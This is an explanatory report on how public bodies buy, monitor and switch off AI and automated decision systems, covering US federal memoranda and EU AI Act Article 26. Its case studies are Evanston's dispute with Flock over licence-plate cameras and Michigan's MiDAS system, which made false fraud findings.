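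Agencies can also publish their AI inventories late or remove information from them. The Small Business Administration had used AI since at least 2021 but did not publish an inventory until spring 2026, FedScoop reported. Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, three months after the deadline. It changed the status of a high-impact tool, which immigration officers use to capture and analyse number plates, from "deployed" back to "pilot", although the tool had been operational since September 2025. It also deleted the entries on the tool's safeguards, all of which were marked "in-progress", according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Pilots do not need these safeguards, so the new label removed the obligation without changing how officers used the tool.

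Waivers have been rare. FedScoop found one in use, at the Department of Energy's Los Alamos laboratory, for a document search tool that the department did not classify as high-impact. Agencies probably have little need for waivers, because a written decision that a use is not high-impact exempts it from every safeguard at once and does not have to be renewed each year.

### Contract terms

The second memorandum, M-25-22, is OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It applies to contracts from solicitations issued from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that agencies renew or extend from that date. The Federal Transit Administration only advises transit agencies to secure access to data, but OMB requires federal agencies to put terms like these in their contracts:

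- The vendor may not use the agency's non-public data, or the system's results, to train commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.
- The agency can regularly monitor and evaluate the system, using test data that the vendor should not be able to see.
- The vendor must give the agency the access and time it needs for independent tests, or carry out tests detailed enough for others to check.
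- The agency has protection against lock-in, such as portable data and models and a handover of knowledge when it changes vendor.

The terms on updates are weaker. OMB encourages but does not require agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version and return to the old one if the new one fails. It also says agencies should consider requiring notice of new features. The faulty update behind Hong Kong's signalling collision is a good reason for an agency to make both terms compulsory. The memorandum also does not specifically require vendors to report incidents.

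Federal record-keeping rules also leave a gap. In its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, the National Archives says that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or an answer counts as one depends on circumstances such as whether the agency relied on it in a decision. Some records are "transitory", and the agency may destroy them when it no longer needs them. An agency that wants to be able to explain a decision two years later should therefore specify in advance what the vendor must log and how long the logs must be kept.

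Government agencies can have trouble sharing the output of vendors' AI systems and testing them when their contracts don't secure the rights to do so. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 13 purchases under contracts awarded between 2018 and early 2025. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share one system's damage assessments with other federal and state bodies because it had not obtained the data rights at the start. For another project, FEMA was short of time and used an existing contract that did not allow it to require testing after the award. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed had trouble establishing data ownership and testing AI adequately. The sample is small and not representative, but American transit agencies reported the same difficulties in their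 shuttle pilots.

GAO also found that the four agencies whose purchases it examined did not systematically record what they learned. Veterans Affairs retired a suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 because the improvement it offered did not justify its cost, but did not write down the lessons for its other tools of that kind. A national accident investigator records such lessons for railways, but a failed AI purchase may leave no public report.

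### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Article 26 gives the deployer of a high-risk system duties of its own, so a city cannot leave safety entirely to its vendor. High-risk uses include deciding who receives public benefits or must repay them, screening job applicants and certain kinds of police work. The deployer must:

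1. follow the provider's instructions, and assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system;
2. monitor how it works, and keep the logs it generates for at least six months, as far as those logs are under the deployer's control;
3. suspend use, and inform the provider and the national supervisory authority without undue delay, if it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed;
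4. report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the authority.

A public body must also tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. It may not use such a system if the system should be registered in the EU's database but is not.

The limit on logs matters most when the system runs on the vendor's servers. The provider must keep the logs it controls, so a record should exist, but Article 26 does not itself give the public body a right to read it. That right has to come from the contract.

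The European duty to suspend is stronger than its American equivalent in one respect. A European deployer must stop using a system as soon as it has reason to suspect a serious risk, while a US federal agency must stop mainly when its safeguards are missing or fail. Serious incidents also include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so wrongly accusing thousands of people of fraud could qualify even if nobody was physically hurt.

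| | US federal agencies | EU public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Who monitors? | The agency | The deployer, following the provider's instructions |
| Who keeps the logs? | Depends on the contract and on records law | The deployer or the provider, whichever controls them |
| When must use stop? | When safeguards are missing or the risks cannot be reduced | When there is reason to suspect a serious risk |
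| Who must be told? | OMB, through inventories and reports | The provider and the supervisory authority |

As passed in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties in listed uses such as benefits and policing, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Under either timetable, a public body that signs a contract of several years in late 2026 should expect the duties to apply before the contract ends.

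Article 2 exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle-approval and rail-interoperability laws, such as road vehicles and trains, from most of the Act, including Article 26. Lawmakers must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write future rules under those laws. A self-driving bus in Hamburg therefore stays under vehicle law, while AI that acts as a safety component in managing the city's road traffic can be high-risk under the Act. The same transport department could have to suspend its traffic-control software under the Act but rely on vehicle law to withdraw its buses.

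### Evanston's cameras

Neither the federal memoranda nor the AI Act covers an Illinois city that rents cameras. In 2025 Evanston, a suburb of Chicago, had 19 cameras from Flock Safety, 18 fixed and one that could be attached to a police car. According to Capitol News Illinois, the cameras read the number plates of passing cars and record details such as the make and model in a database that police forces, governments and private companies can search and share.

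Since 2023, Illinois law has barred operators of licence-plate cameras from sharing the data for enforcing immigration or abortion laws. The Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, ordered an audit after a report that police from another state had used Flock to search for a woman who had recently had an abortion. Giannoulias alleged that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. Flock disputes the audit's findings, according to Ban the Cams' *Flock contract termination talks persist after cameras reinstalled, city orders cease-and-desist* (2025), a campaign group's summary of local reporting. But Michigan Public (2026) reported that the company had admitted in August to running a pilot programme with Customs and Border Protection.

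The City of Evanston's *City Deactivates Flock Cameras & Terminates Contract* (2025), the city's own explanation, cites the audit and Flock's admission that it had not set up separate permissions for federal users to ensure that local rules were followed. Evanston's compliance with its legal duty over its data therefore depended on settings in a vendor's network. Several Californian cities also learned that Flock's national network had received their data without their officials' knowledge.

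Evanston deactivated the cameras on 26 August and gave notice to end the contract on 26 September. Until then its police could still search data from other agencies on the network, although the city no longer contributed any.

By 8 September Flock had taken down 15 of the 18 fixed cameras. Later that month it put them all back, apparently without the city's authorisation, according to Evanston RoundTable's *City covers Flock cameras while waiting for removal*. Evanston sent a cease-and-desist order and covered the cameras in plastic sheeting to stop them photographing plates. Flock said that the cameras were inactive, that it would remove them, and that it hoped to address the city's concerns and resume their "successful partnership". It did not answer the newspaper's questions about why it had reinstalled the cameras or about irregularities in its public data for Evanston.

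On 30 September, four days after the date the city had set for the contract to end, the two sides were still discussing its termination.

Flock may have reinstalled the Evanston cameras because of an administrative mistake. Cambridge Day (2025) called the reinstallation a "miscommunication" like the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had its 16 cameras removed in October 2025. The City of Cambridge (2025) announced that Flock's technicians installed two more there in late November under an old work order that the company should have cancelled. Cambridge treated this as a material breach and ended the contract. Grass Valley, California, also found its cameras back up after removal, allegedly because of one of Flock's automated systems, according to TechRadar's *Flock’s controversial cameras were removed from this Californian city over privacy concerns*.

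A mistake by Flock's scheduling system would be less alarming than deliberate defiance, but in either case Evanston, which had exercised its right to switch the system off, depended on Flock to carry out the order and confirm that the cameras were inactive. Verona, Wisconsin, had similar difficulties, according to emails obtained by 404 Media. The city repeatedly asked Flock to remove its cameras, and one of the company's work orders scheduled maintenance instead. Cities have covered cameras partly because they were unsure whether they could legally remove the company's equipment or confirm that it had stopped recording.

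Covering the cameras with plastic sheeting was therefore the only way Evanston could stop the surveillance and check by itself that it had stopped. A city can do better with a contract that lets it cut the power and remove the equipment on the day it gives notice. It also needs a list of everyone who has searched its data, because removing a camera does not retrieve data that other agencies have already copied.

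This dependence grows when one vendor supplies several systems. In March 2026 the Police Accountability Board in Berkeley, California, warned in *Flock Safety* (2026) that three proposals before the city would leave Flock supplying all of the police department's active surveillance systems, including cameras and drones.

### Michigan's fraud system

A state audit alerted Evanston to its problem. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), built and supported by private contractors including Fast Enterprises, SAS and CSG Government Solutions. The system was wrong most of the time, and the agency took nearly two years to stop it.

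MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. Sometimes it spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so that someone who had worked for a few weeks before losing the job appeared to have been paid while claiming benefits. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If no answer came within ten days, the system could classify the claim as fraudulent. The penalty was four times the money in dispute, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

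The agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015. It later reviewed 22,427 findings that the system had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. In a wider review, about 44% of the findings made with some employee involvement were also wrong. In all, the state had falsely accused about 40,000 people.

The second figure is relevant to the dispute about federal hiring. Errors were far less common when a human was involved, but nearly half of those accusations were still false. This shows that having an official somewhere in the process is weak evidence that anyone reached the decision independently. The comparison does not measure the effect of review alone, because the cases may have differed in other ways.

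Claimants sued in federal and state courts. In the federal case, an appeals court ruled in 2019 that a claim that individual officials had violated due process, the right to fair notice and a hearing, could go ahead. The claimants also sued the vendors in that case but won no judgment against them. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process under the state constitution. Three months later the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

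About 3,000 people were eligible for a share, a small fraction of those accused. The state had separately refunded about $21 million that it had wrongly collected. The public therefore paid most of the known cost, and the people accused bore the rest through legal fees, damaged credit and, in some cases, bankruptcy. Michigan, like SMRT after the Joo Koon collision, was the body that dealt with the public, and it paid first. Whether Michigan could recover anything from a vendor depended on its contracts.

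The newer rules might not have covered MiDAS. OMB's memoranda do not bind state agencies, and M-25-21 excludes from its definition of AI any system whose behaviour comes only from rules that people wrote. The EU's definition has a similar limit. MiDAS seems to have worked largely from fixed rules, but losing wages to the state harms a person just as much when the software is simple. A public body would do better to apply these safeguards to any system that makes or shapes serious decisions about people, whatever the technology.

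### Harm that nobody sees at the time

A bus crash leads to an investigation because passengers call for help, someone photographs the damage, and the operator takes the bus out of service. But when MiDAS wrongly accused someone of fraud, the agency's records showed a successful finding and money owed to the state. These errors made the system look productive, so the agency had no obvious reason to look for them.

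An agency can compensate for this by checking random decisions, including ones nobody has appealed, provided that somebody can establish the correct answer. At MiDAS's error rate, of ten randomly chosen automatic findings, about nine would have been wrong, and an employee could have checked all ten in a few days. Random checks are much less useful for a driverless bus, whose dangerous errors may be thousands of kilometres apart.

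People affected by a decision can also monitor the system, but only if they know about the decision. Michigan's claimants could have corrected the record within days if the questionnaires had reached them. Drivers normally don't learn that an officer in another state has searched for their plate. For surveillance, the agency therefore needs its own record of who made each search and why, and someone outside the police needs to read it.

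Switching off an AI system is less disruptive than stopping a bus fleet, because an agency can usually return to deciding cases by hand, which causes delays but strands no passengers. But switching it off also does less to resolve the harm. A stopped bus can't hit anyone else, and the people it has already hurt know who they are, whereas an agency that switches off faulty software must still find everyone it wronged, cancel their debts and return their money. It can do that only if it kept records of each decision and its contract lets it read them after the vendor has gone.
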